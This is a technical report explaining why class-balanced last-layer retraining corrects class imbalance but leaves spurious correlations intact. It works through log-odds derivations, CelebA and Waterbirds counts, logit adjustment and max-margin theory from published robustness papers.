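# Why class-balanced retraining fixes class imbalance but not spurious correlation, and how to tell the two failures apart

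## What are class imbalance, spurious correlation and worst-group accuracy?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed list of classes. Class imbalance and spurious correlation are two properties of training data that can make a classifier fail on one kind of input while its average accuracy stays high. Under class imbalance, some classes have far fewer training examples than others. Under spurious correlation, a property that does not determine the class often appears with it in the training data. Retraining the final layer of a network on data with equal class sizes removes the effect of class imbalance but leaves most of a spurious correlation in place.

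CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has both class imbalance and a spurious correlation. The usual task is to classify whether the person in a picture has blond hair. Of the 162,770 training images, 24,267 (about 15%) show a blond person, and only 1,387 (under 1%) show a blond man. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) reports that a standard image network trained on this task reached 94.8% average accuracy on the test images, but only 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex. On the training images, accuracy for the worst combination was 99.9%, so the low accuracy appeared only on new images.

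Blond men are so few that a classifier that got all of them wrong and everybody else right would still have an average accuracy above 99%. A classifier that answered "not blond" to every training picture would score 85%.

Two properties of the CelebA data could cause such a failure. Blond people of either sex are scarce, so a network may learn to predict "not blond" when the image is ambiguous. Also, 94% of the blond people are women, compared with 52% of the others, so the network may learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine how much each property contributes.

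### Classes, attributes and groups

Each training example consists of an input $x$, a class label $y$ and an attribute $a$, which may or may not be labelled. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the class, such as the colour of the hair or the shape of a bird. A spurious attribute accompanies the class in the training data without determining it. Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on where the classifier will be used, since the same pattern may hold in one setting but not in another. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a medical case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray images.

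A group is all the examples that share one class and one attribute value. CelebA has four: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. A minority group is small compared with the other groups in its class. Blond women are therefore a majority group, even though blond is the minority class. Some papers define the term more formally. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) applies it to every group except the largest in its class, so the 66,874 non-blond men are a minority group because there are 71,629 non-blond women.

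Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight, so blond men together account for under 1% of what ERM minimises. The attribute does not appear in the formula at all.

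Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group:

$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\text{ in group } g\big).$$

Accuracy on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst-group accuracy. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 80% will therefore get at least 80% of examples right whatever the proportions of the groups, provided the distribution of examples within each group doesn't change.

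Published worst-group accuracies need careful interpretation. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one picture changes their accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Tuning has a much larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues got 46.9% on CelebA with ERM, close to the figure of Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got 79.7%, also with ERM. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data set aside for such choices). This selection required attribute labels, so an ERM baseline chosen this way has already used information about the groups.

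### The last layer of a network

A neural network classifier divides into two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an input into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features. ResNet-50, the image network in most of these experiments, produces 2,048 of them. The final linear layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant,

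$$s_y(x)=w_y\cdot\phi(x)+b_y,$$

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. With two classes this layer has 4,098 adjustable numbers, out of more than 23 million in the whole network.

Last-layer retraining starts by training the whole network by ERM. It then freezes the feature extractor and replaces the final layer with a new linear layer, fitted to the features of held-out examples. This second stage is ordinary logistic regression and takes little computation. The held-out examples should be new to the network, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on data from the first stage gave clearly worse results.

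This can only help if the features already contain what the classifier needs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that on Waterbirds, an image set in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. An ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had learned features that identify the birds, but the background outweighed them when the two conflicted. They concluded that the fault lies largely in the weights $w_y$, which retraining can change. Pretraining on a large general image collection probably helped, though the paper reports similar results on simpler images without it.

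### Balancing classes and balancing groups

Class balancing gives every class the same total weight in training. There are three common ways to do it, and each can be illustrated with CelebA's 24,267 pictures of blond people and 138,503 pictures of non-blond people.

- Subsetting removes random examples from the larger classes, once, before training begins, until every class is as small as the smallest. On CelebA it keeps all the blond pictures and 24,267 of the others.
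- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws the examples differently: first a class, with equal probability for each, then an example from that class. On CelebA each blond picture comes up about 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on minority-class examples by the ratio of the class sizes. On CelebA a mistake on a blond picture costs about 5.7 times as much as the same mistake on a non-blond one.

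Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation, but subsetting, upsampling and upweighting can behave quite differently in practice. Names also vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues call subsetting "subsampling" and upsampling "reweighting", and other authors use other names, so it is safer to check which procedure a paper used than to rely on the name.

None of the three techniques uses the attribute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) points out that the groups within a class often remain imbalanced after the classes are balanced.

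Group balancing applies the same operations to groups, so it requires knowing the attribute of every example involved. It can also discard most of the data. Subsetting all four CelebA groups to the size of the smallest leaves 5,548 training images, or 3.4% of the original set.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, avoids most of this expense. It trains the feature extractor on all the training data, then retrains only the last layer on a group-balanced held-out set. That set can be very small. CelebA's validation data include only 182 blond men, so a group-balanced set can have at most 728 pictures, while the last layer takes 2,048 features as input. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. Class-balanced last-layer retraining follows the same procedure but balances classes instead of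 groups, so it needs only class labels.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups between the training data and the setting where the classifier is used. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide it into four basic types. They describe an input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a class as a product:

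$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume to be the same in training and in use. The second is the evidence from the attribute. It equals one when the attribute is independent of the class, given the core features. The third is the frequency of the class. (If the core features settled the class beyond all doubt, the second factor would always be one. An attribute can sway a prediction only where they leave some room.)

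Spurious correlation distorts the attribute factor. In training, $a$ is much more common with class $y$ than it is overall, but this is not true in the test setting. A classifier that has learned the training pattern therefore becomes too confident of $y$ whenever $a$ appears. Class imbalance distorts $P(y)$ instead. One class is much more frequent than another in training but not in testing, so predictions are biased towards the frequent class regardless of the attribute.

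In attribute imbalance, some attribute value is rare in training but not in use. Suppose that 5% of the landbirds and 5% of the waterbirds in a training set appeared on water. The background would not help predict the type of bird, but the network might recognise birds on water poorly because it was trained on few of them. Attribute generalisation is the extreme case, in which an attribute value never occurs in training but does occur in use.

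Real datasets usually have more than one of these types of shift. Yang and colleagues classify CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance, Waterbirds as having both of these plus attribute imbalance, and CivilComments, a set of online comments, as having attribute and class imbalance. They also measure how strong each shift is.

Yang and colleagues treat class imbalance as one kind of subpopulation shift, and later work such as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) adopts the same division. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also models the shift broadly, as any change in subgroup proportions. Other papers separate the problems that Yang and colleagues group together. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses subpopulation shift to mean that spurious features correlate with the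 label. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift from label shift, the usual statistical term for a change in class frequencies. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) distinguishes class-wise from attribute-wise imbalance, and gives the example of an image collection whose attributes remain very uneven after its classes are balanced.

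From here on, this report uses "subpopulation shift" in the broad sense, which includes both class imbalance and spurious correlation. A claim that a method "handles subpopulation shift" is therefore incomplete unless we know which type of shift the data contained.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets and two text datasets. The counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The last column shows each count as a share of its class total.

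| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 95.0% |
| | landbird | water background | 184 | 5.0% |
| | waterbird | land background | 56 | 5.0% |
| | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 95.0% |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 51.7% |
| | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 48.3% |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 94.3% |
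| | blond | male | 1,387 | 5.7% |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 62.1% |
| | non-toxic | identity mentioned | 90,337 | 37.9% |
| | toxic | no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 41.7% |
| | toxic | identity mentioned | 17,784 | 58.3% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 83.7% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 16.3% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 97.8% |
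| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 2.2% |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 97.1% |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 2.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each class is on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between land and water, though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. Retraining a last layer on the validation images therefore automatically uses balanced backgrounds within each class, which complicates several of the results on this dataset. Some of the labels are wrong, but most papers keep them so that results can be compared. Idrissi and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues, print the dataset's counts with land and water swapped.

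In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, including male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian and Muslim. Its classes are the most imbalanced of the four datasets, at nearly eight to one, but class and attribute are fairly weakly correlated. A second version treats each identity as a separate attribute, so its groups overlap, and worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

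MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The classifier decides whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with one of these words, so most authors treat MultiNLI as a spurious correlation benchmark. Yang and colleagues mark it only for attribute imbalance, presumably because just 7% of all pairs contain one of the words.

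Each of the three MultiNLI classes makes up almost exactly a third of the data. Class balancing therefore has almost no imbalance to correct, so if class-balanced retraining changes worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, the cause must be something other than class sizes.

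## Why does class-balanced retraining repair class imbalance?

Class balancing works because class frequency enters a classifier's prediction as a separate term, and equal class weights remove that term. This term depends only on the class counts, so removing it amounts to moving the decision threshold by a known constant.

### The three terms

Take two classes, a frequent class 0 and a rare class 1. Dividing Bayes' rule for class 1 by Bayes' rule for class 0 cancels $P(x)$ and gives the odds of the rare class. The logarithm of the odds is positive when the rare class is the more probable one:

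$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 0)}+\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}.$$

Now describe the input by its core features and its attribute, and assume that these are independent given the class. In Waterbirds, this means that among waterbirds the shape of the bird gives no information about the background. The assumption is reasonable there, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. It is less safe for CelebA, where the hair and the face belong to the same person. Under this assumption the log-odds have three terms:

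$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid 1)}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid 0)}}_{\text{core features}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid 1)}{P(a\mid 0)}}_{\text{attribute}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}}_{\text{class frequency}}.$$

Without the assumption, the attribute term would also depend on the core features, but the class frequency term would be the same.

Class balancing gives each class probability ½ in the data. It doesn't change the mix of examples within each class, so $P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)$ and $P(a\mid y)$ stay the same, and so do the core and attribute terms. The class frequency term becomes $\log(½/½)=0$.

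A classifier trained by ERM with accurate probability estimates predicts the rare class when the evidence (the sum of the core and attribute terms) exceeds $\log\big(P(0)/P(1)\big)$. After balancing, this threshold is zero. For CelebA, balancing lowers the threshold by $\log(138{,}503/24{,}267)\approx1.74$ for every image.

### An example with a 9:1 imbalance

Suppose that 90% of the examples belong to class 0 and 10% to class 1, and that there is no spurious attribute. Suppose also that an input's core features are three times as probable under class 1 as under class 0. Because class 0 is nine times as frequent, the overall odds are 3 to 1 for class 0, and ERM predicts class 0. Balancing makes the classes equally frequent, so the odds become 3 to 1 for class 1 and the prediction changes.

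For example, suppose the core feature is a single number $x$ that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean −1 in the frequent class and +1 in the rare class. The evidence for the rare class is $2x$. ERM predicts the rare class when $2x>\log 9$, or $x>1.10$, whereas the balanced classifier predicts it when $x>0$.

| | ERM | Class-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on the frequent class | 98.2% | 84.1% |
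| Accuracy on the rare class | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Average accuracy at 9:1 | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| Share of rare-class predictions that are right | 74% | 37% |

The feature is equally informative in both columns. ERM has the better average accuracy, and it is the better classifier if the classes keep their 9:1 proportions in use and all mistakes are equally bad. Balancing is a repair only if the proportions will change or if accuracy on the rare class matters for its own sake. It also causes many false alarms, because the frequent class is so large that even a small error rate on it adds up.

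### Why the last layer is the place to intervene

Moving the threshold only requires changing the constants $b_y$ in the final layer. This is enough if the features already separate the classes reasonably well. The first large-scale tests of whether they do were in long-tailed recognition, where a few classes have many examples and most have few.

Earlier methods for long-tailed data rebalanced the training of the whole network. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, pointed out that this made it impossible to tell whether an improvement came from better features or from shifted decision boundaries. To separate the two, they first trained the whole network on the data as it was, for 90 passes in most experiments. Then they froze the feature extractor, reset the final layer to random values and trained only that layer for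 10 more passes with class-balanced sampling. They called this classifier retraining (cRT). It reuses the original training data, whereas DFR uses a held-out set.

One of the datasets was ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, and a balanced test set. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 network in per cent, with classes grouped by their number of training images.

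| Training procedure | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling throughout | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary training, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary training, then last layer retrained (cRT) | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 7.7% to 27.0% and lowered it on the most frequent ones by 4.4 points. Retraining the rest of the network as well gave a worse result. A lower learning rate made up most of the difference, reaching 48.8% over all classes, but retraining only the last layer was still better. On Places-LT, a scene dataset, cRT raised overall accuracy from 30.2% to 36.7%. The gain was smaller on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced dataset of 8,142 species, where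 a ResNet-50 improved from 65.8% to 67.6%.

Kang and colleagues noticed that after ordinary training, the last layer's weight vectors $w_y$ were longer for frequent classes, which gives those classes larger scores. In another experiment, they kept the direction of every weight vector and learned only one scaling factor per class. This reached 49.9% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, slightly more than retraining all of the layer's roughly two million weights. The network had therefore already learned usable directions for the rare classes, and much of the error came from the relative size of the scores.

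### Logit adjustment

If the correction is a known constant, there should be no need to retrain anything. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, applied it directly to the scores of a trained network, which are also called logits. Their rule predicts the class

$$\arg\max_y\;\big[s_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\big],$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data and $\tau$ is a tuning parameter, equal to 1 in the basic case. With a 9:1 imbalance, the rule raises the rare class's score relative to the other by $\log 9\approx2.2$, exactly the shift in the example above. Menon and colleagues note that the technique itself is old. Their contribution was to adapt it to neural networks and to show what it optimises.

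The goal is to minimize the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. The classifier that minimizes it picks the class $y$ with the highest $P(x\mid y)$, so it doesn't depend on class frequencies. Subtracting $\log\pi_y$ from each class's score, where $\pi_y$ is the class frequency, gives this classifier if the original scores represent the true probabilities. Rescaling the weight vectors may not, because if a rare class has a negative score and another class has a positive one, no positive scaling factors can rank the rare class first, though adding a constant to its score can.

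Menon and colleagues also found that whether frequent classes have longer weight vectors depends on the optimiser. They did with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which Kang and colleagues used in most experiments. With Adam, another common optimiser, vector length was either unrelated to class frequency or greater for rarer classes. Shortening the longest vectors therefore does not work in general.

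The same correction can be made during training by adding $\tau\log\pi_y$ to the scores when computing the loss and leaving it out when predicting. For a convex problem, such as fitting a last layer to frozen features, correcting during training and correcting afterwards should give the same predictions. When the whole network is trained, the two may lead to different solutions. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that, for gradient descent in a simplified model, training with the adjustment is equivalent to ordinary training followed by a change to the constants $b_y$. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) extends the method to a wider family of losses that includes the version of Menon and colleagues as a special case.

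This work also shows that upweighting the rare class has little effect when a network fits every training example perfectly, because the loss is then zero under any weighting. The derivation above assumed that the classifier estimates probabilities, which a network that has memorised its training data does poorly. A last layer with 2,048 features can also fit a few hundred held-out examples perfectly, so using new data does not necessarily avoid the problem.

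### How well the class counts predict the correction

In practice, the right shift can differ from the logarithm of the class counts because neural networks are often overconfident. Their scores are then too far apart, so a shift of the standard size is too small. This is why Menon and colleagues include $\tau$. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states that logit adjustment is unbiased only if the network's confidence matches its accuracy on the training distribution.

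*Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the network's own bias from its average predicted probability for each class, and uses that estimate instead of the class counts. Applied after cRT, this raised accuracy from 49.6% to 50.1% on ImageNet-LT and from 71.2% to 72.6% on iNaturalist 2018. These small gains suggest that class-balanced retraining had left some bias in the classifier, but not much.

A larger remaining effect appears in Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained networks with the class frequencies already built into the loss, as in logit adjustment, and then retrained only the final layer on class-balanced batches. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose in all eight of their benchmark settings, by 4.5 to 14.0 points. (The largest gain is an average of three runs that ranged from 5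 to 21 points.)

The second stage used class-balanced batches and also kept the original class frequencies in the loss. By the derivation above, either correction alone would remove the class frequency term, so using both should push predictions too far towards rare classes. Some of the gain may come from this overcorrection, so it isn't clear evidence that logit adjustment had removed only part of the frequency bias. On CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed set of small images, the rarest classes gained 5.2 points at an imbalance of 100 to 1, while the most frequent lost 4.7. Overcorrection probably isn't the whole explanation, since overall accuracy rose slightly in seven of the eight settings, but those changes were not statistically significant.

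The false alarms in the worked example also occur in real data. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares six losses on biological data. Logit adjustment found more of the rare-class examples than ordinary training did, but it had the lowest precision of the six (the share of rare-class predictions that were right). The paper attributes this to a moved threshold rather than better features. A class-weighted loss raised the share of rare examples found by 0.054 and precision by 0.031. A threshold shift alone would not normally raise both, so weighting the loss during training can have effects beyond the one derived here.

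### MIMICNotes, a case of class imbalance alone

MIMICNotes, one of the twelve datasets of Yang and colleagues, comes close to having only class imbalance. The task is to predict whether a patient will die from notes on the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, and the attribute is the patient's gender. The class ratio is about 9 to 1. Class and gender are almost unrelated. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.01, compared with 0.31 for CelebA and 0.87 for Waterbirds.

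In the paper's main comparison, which used no attribute labels, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 80.4%. Seven methods that reweight or resample the classes, or adjust for their frequencies, reached 82.6% to 84.0%, including 83.4% for cRT. The gain is modest, but Yang and colleagues chose every model by its worst-class validation accuracy, which probably helped ERM.

DFR was an exception, at 80.2%. Without attribute labels, it balances classes instead of groups, so the derivation predicts an improvement. But it retrains on the validation set, which has only 3,229 patients, probably about 300 of them in the rare class. That may be too few to fit a good final layer.

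A more detailed MIMICNotes table in the paper's appendix has a much lower ERM figure, so its numbers can't be combined with those above. In that table, cRT raised worst-group accuracy from 24.2% to 73.1%, while average accuracy fell from 91.1% to 77.8%. The lower of the two classes' precisions fell from 60.3% to 26.7%. The effect has the same direction in both tables, but its size is uncertain.

The appendix table also reports the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random rare-class patient above a random patient from the other class. The area was 85.2% for ERM and 84.3% for cRT, so retraining barely changed how the classifier ranked patients, and nearly all of the gain came from shifting the decision threshold. For DFR the area fell to 81.0%, which is consistent with a final layer fitted to too little data.

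### When the rare class has too few examples

Balancing can correct the class frequency term, but the network still has to learn the core term from examples. On ImageNet-LT, cRT reached 27.0% accuracy on the rarest classes, compared with 61.5% on the most frequent ones. If a class has only five pictures, class-balanced sampling repeats those five more often, and they may not cover what the class looks like in general.

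*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes the problem in terms of logit adjustment's assumption that $P(x\mid y)$ is the same in training and in use. This may be true of the underlying distributions, but a handful of examples represents them poorly, and new examples of a rare class tend to lie far apart in feature space. A classifier with the correct threshold will still miss many of them.

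Some researchers have therefore tried to supply the missing examples artificially. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) generates extra feature vectors for the rare classes and trains the final layer on those, instead of only resampling the real ones. Terven and colleagues added synthetic points near the decision boundaries, and on CIFAR-100-LT this lowered accuracy on the rarest classes by about four points compared with retraining alone. Rare classes were often most easily confused with frequent ones, so many of the synthetic points lay close to frequent classes and pulled the boundary the wrong way.

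## Why does class balancing leave a spurious correlation in place?

Class balancing removes the class frequency term from the log-odds but leaves the attribute term unchanged, because each class keeps the same mix of attributes. In CelebA, 94.3% of the blond people are women, and that share stays the same when balancing raises blond people from 15% of the training data to half.

### The log odds ratio under class balancing

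Let $n_{ya}$ be the number of training examples with class $y$ and attribute value $a$, where both are 0 or 1. The log odds ratio measures how strongly class and attribute go together:

$$\theta=\log\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

It is zero when class and attribute are independent. Class balancing multiplies every count in class $y$ by the same constant $c_y$. (Upweighting does this exactly. Upsampling and subsetting pick examples at random, so they do it on average.) The log odds ratio of the balanced data is then

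$$\log\frac{(c_1n_{11})(c_0n_{00})}{(c_1n_{10})(c_0n_{01})}=\log\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}=\theta,$$

because $c_0$ and $c_1$ each appear once above the line and once below it.

This holds for any positive constants, so giving the rare class more weight would not help. Balancing only the attribute, so that men and women get equal total weight whatever their hair colour, does not help either, because the constants then multiply the columns of the table instead of the rows and cancel in the same way. Group balancing gives each of the four groups its own multiplier and makes the four counts equal, so $\theta=\log 1=0$.

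The table shows how subsetting affects CelebA, calculated from the training counts that LaBonte and colleagues published. The class-balanced column gives expected counts.

| | Original | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 | 1,387 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 | 1,387 |
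| Odds ratio | 15.4 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Log odds ratio | 2.73 | 2.73 | 0 |

### What the counts predict for each group

For each attribute value $a$, the attribute term and the class frequency term add up to a single number, the offset $\log(n_{1a}/n_{0a})$. A positive offset favors class 1 before the classifier considers the core features, and a negative offset favors class 0. The table gives the offsets for all four benchmarks, calculated from the published counts. They describe an ideal classifier with accurate probabilities, assuming, as before, that the core features and the attribute are independent given the class.

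| Dataset and class | Attribute value | Offset before balancing | Offset after class balancing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA, blond | female | −1.14 | +0.60 |
| | male | −3.88 | −2.13 |
| Waterbirds, waterbird | land background | −4.13 | −2.94 |
| | water background | +1.75 | +2.94 |
| CivilComments, toxic | no identity mentioned | −2.45 | −0.40 |
| | identity mentioned | −1.63 | +0.43 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction rather than entailment | no negation | −0.16 | −0.16 |
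| | negation | +1.99 | +2.00 |

A blond man in CelebA has an offset of −3.88, with −1.74 from class frequency and −2.13 from gender. The classifier predicts "blond" only if his hair's appearance is at least 48 times as probable for a blond person as for a non-blond one. Class balancing removes the class-frequency part, which lowers the required ratio to about 8. For a blond woman, the ratio falls from 3.1 to 0.55, so the classifier will call her blond even if her hair looks somewhat more typical of non-blond people. Balancing leaves the gap between the offsets of men and women unchanged at 2.73, which is the log odds ratio between gender and blond hair.

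We can illustrate the possible effect on accuracy by adding the CelebA offsets to the example from the previous section, in which one normally distributed core feature gives evidence of $2x$. The resulting accuracies are as follows.

| | ERM | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond women | 66.6% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| Blond men | 17.4% | 47.3% | 84.1% |
| Non-blond women | 94.2% | 75.8% | 84.1% |
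| Non-blond men | 99.8% | 98.1% | 84.1% |

Class balancing nearly triples accuracy on blond men, the worst group, but the within-class accuracy gap between blond women and blond men only shrinks from 49 points to 43. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve a lot while the spurious correlation remains intact.

In Waterbirds, class balancing helps one minority group and harms the other. The offset against a waterbird on land shrinks from −4.13 to −2.94. For a landbird on water, the offset towards "waterbird" grows from 1.75 to 2.94, because balancing removes the advantage landbirds had as the more frequent class. This applies to data with the training set's proportions, but not to the validation images, whose backgrounds are evenly split within each class.

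In CivilComments, the class term (−2.06) is much larger than the attribute terms (−0.40 and +0.43), so class balancing should help nearly as much as group balancing. But in MultiNLI, the classes are already almost equal in size, so class balancing leaves the offset towards "contradiction" at about 2 for an entailment that contains a negation word.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, give a formal basis for treating the whole offset as the error to correct. Their goal is the highest average accuracy over groups, with every group counting equally. If each input shows clearly which attribute value it has, the best classifier picks the class with the highest

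$$s_y(x)-\log P(y,a),$$

where $s_y(x)$ is the score from an accurate ERM classifier and $P(y,a)$ is the share of the group in the training data. For men in CelebA, this raises the score for "blond" relative to "non-blond" by 3.88, whereas ordinary logit adjustment raises it by 1.74 for everyone. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) derives a similar correction for a classifier that first scores each group and then combines the group scores into class scores.

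### Would a good classifier use the attribute at all?

The offsets matter only if the core features leave some doubt about the class. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the core features are meant to determine the label in both CelebA (hair colour) and Waterbirds (the bird's body). The ideal classifier for the training data would then ignore the attribute and work equally well on every group. Trained networks use the attribute anyway, which still has to be explained.

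Class balancing leaves a spurious correlation in place partly because the last layer receives only the network's features, which are an imperfect record of hair colour. Even on plain grey backgrounds, the Waterbirds network of Kirichenko and colleagues got about 6% of its worst group wrong. Where the learned core features are ambiguous, the spurious attribute provides extra information about the training labels, and using it lowers the training loss. This is true even with unlimited class-balanced data, so a last layer fitted to such data would still use the attribute.

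Noisy features are only part of the explanation. Several theoretical papers study settings in which the classes are the same size from the start, so class balancing changes nothing, and the models still come to rely on the attribute.

### Memorising the exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) finds that when a model is already large enough to fit every training example, making it larger can raise the error on minority groups even while it lowers the average error. Simulations and experiments on two image datasets show that this effect is driven by the ratio of majority to minority examples and by how noisy the spurious attribute is compared with the core features.

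Training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A model that relies on the spurious attribute gets the majority groups right and has to memorise only the minority groups. A model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example for which that feature is misleading, and most of those belong to the majority groups. Waterbirds has 240 minority examples among its 4,795 training images. If the learned core feature were wrong for 10% of all images (a figure chosen for illustration), relying on it would leave about 480 images to memorise, twice as many as relying on the background. Memorising the minority examples helps the model reach perfect training accuracy but doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land.

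### When the core feature is perfect

The memorisation argument depends on the core features being noisy. Puli and colleagues remove that condition as well. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the spurious attribute $z$ matches it 90% of the time. The first input coordinate is $Bz$, where the constant $B$ scales up the spurious attribute. The second is $y$ itself, a perfect core feature, so a linear classifier that used it alone would never make a mistake. The remaining coordinates are random noise.

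A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates and $B=10$ reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test data in which the attribute matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the attribute matched the label and about 30% of the others.

The spurious correlation remains because of which classifier training finds among the many that fit the training data perfectly. The margin of an example is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, continued training with the usual loss moves towards the max-margin classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature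 but only 0.1 on the spurious feature, which is ten times as large.

That leaves the minority examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but the model can fit them by adding weights that point along the noise in those particular examples. The effect of these weights on the minority training examples grows in proportion to the number of coordinates $d$, while their effect on other examples is a sum of random terms that grows only as $\sqrt d$. With enough coordinates, the model can therefore fit the minority examples without misclassifying the rest.

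Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious attribute than on the perfect core feature, with probability at least $1-\frac{1}{3n}$, if the number of examples $n$ is large enough and the number of minority examples $k$ satisfies

$$k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1\,k\log(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. A corollary extends the result to models with fewer weights than training examples, provided that the minority is small enough, so the failure does not require an oversized model. They also prove that when there are fewer coordinates than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every example would use only the core feature. This supports their view that the preference for large margins is at fault in this setting.

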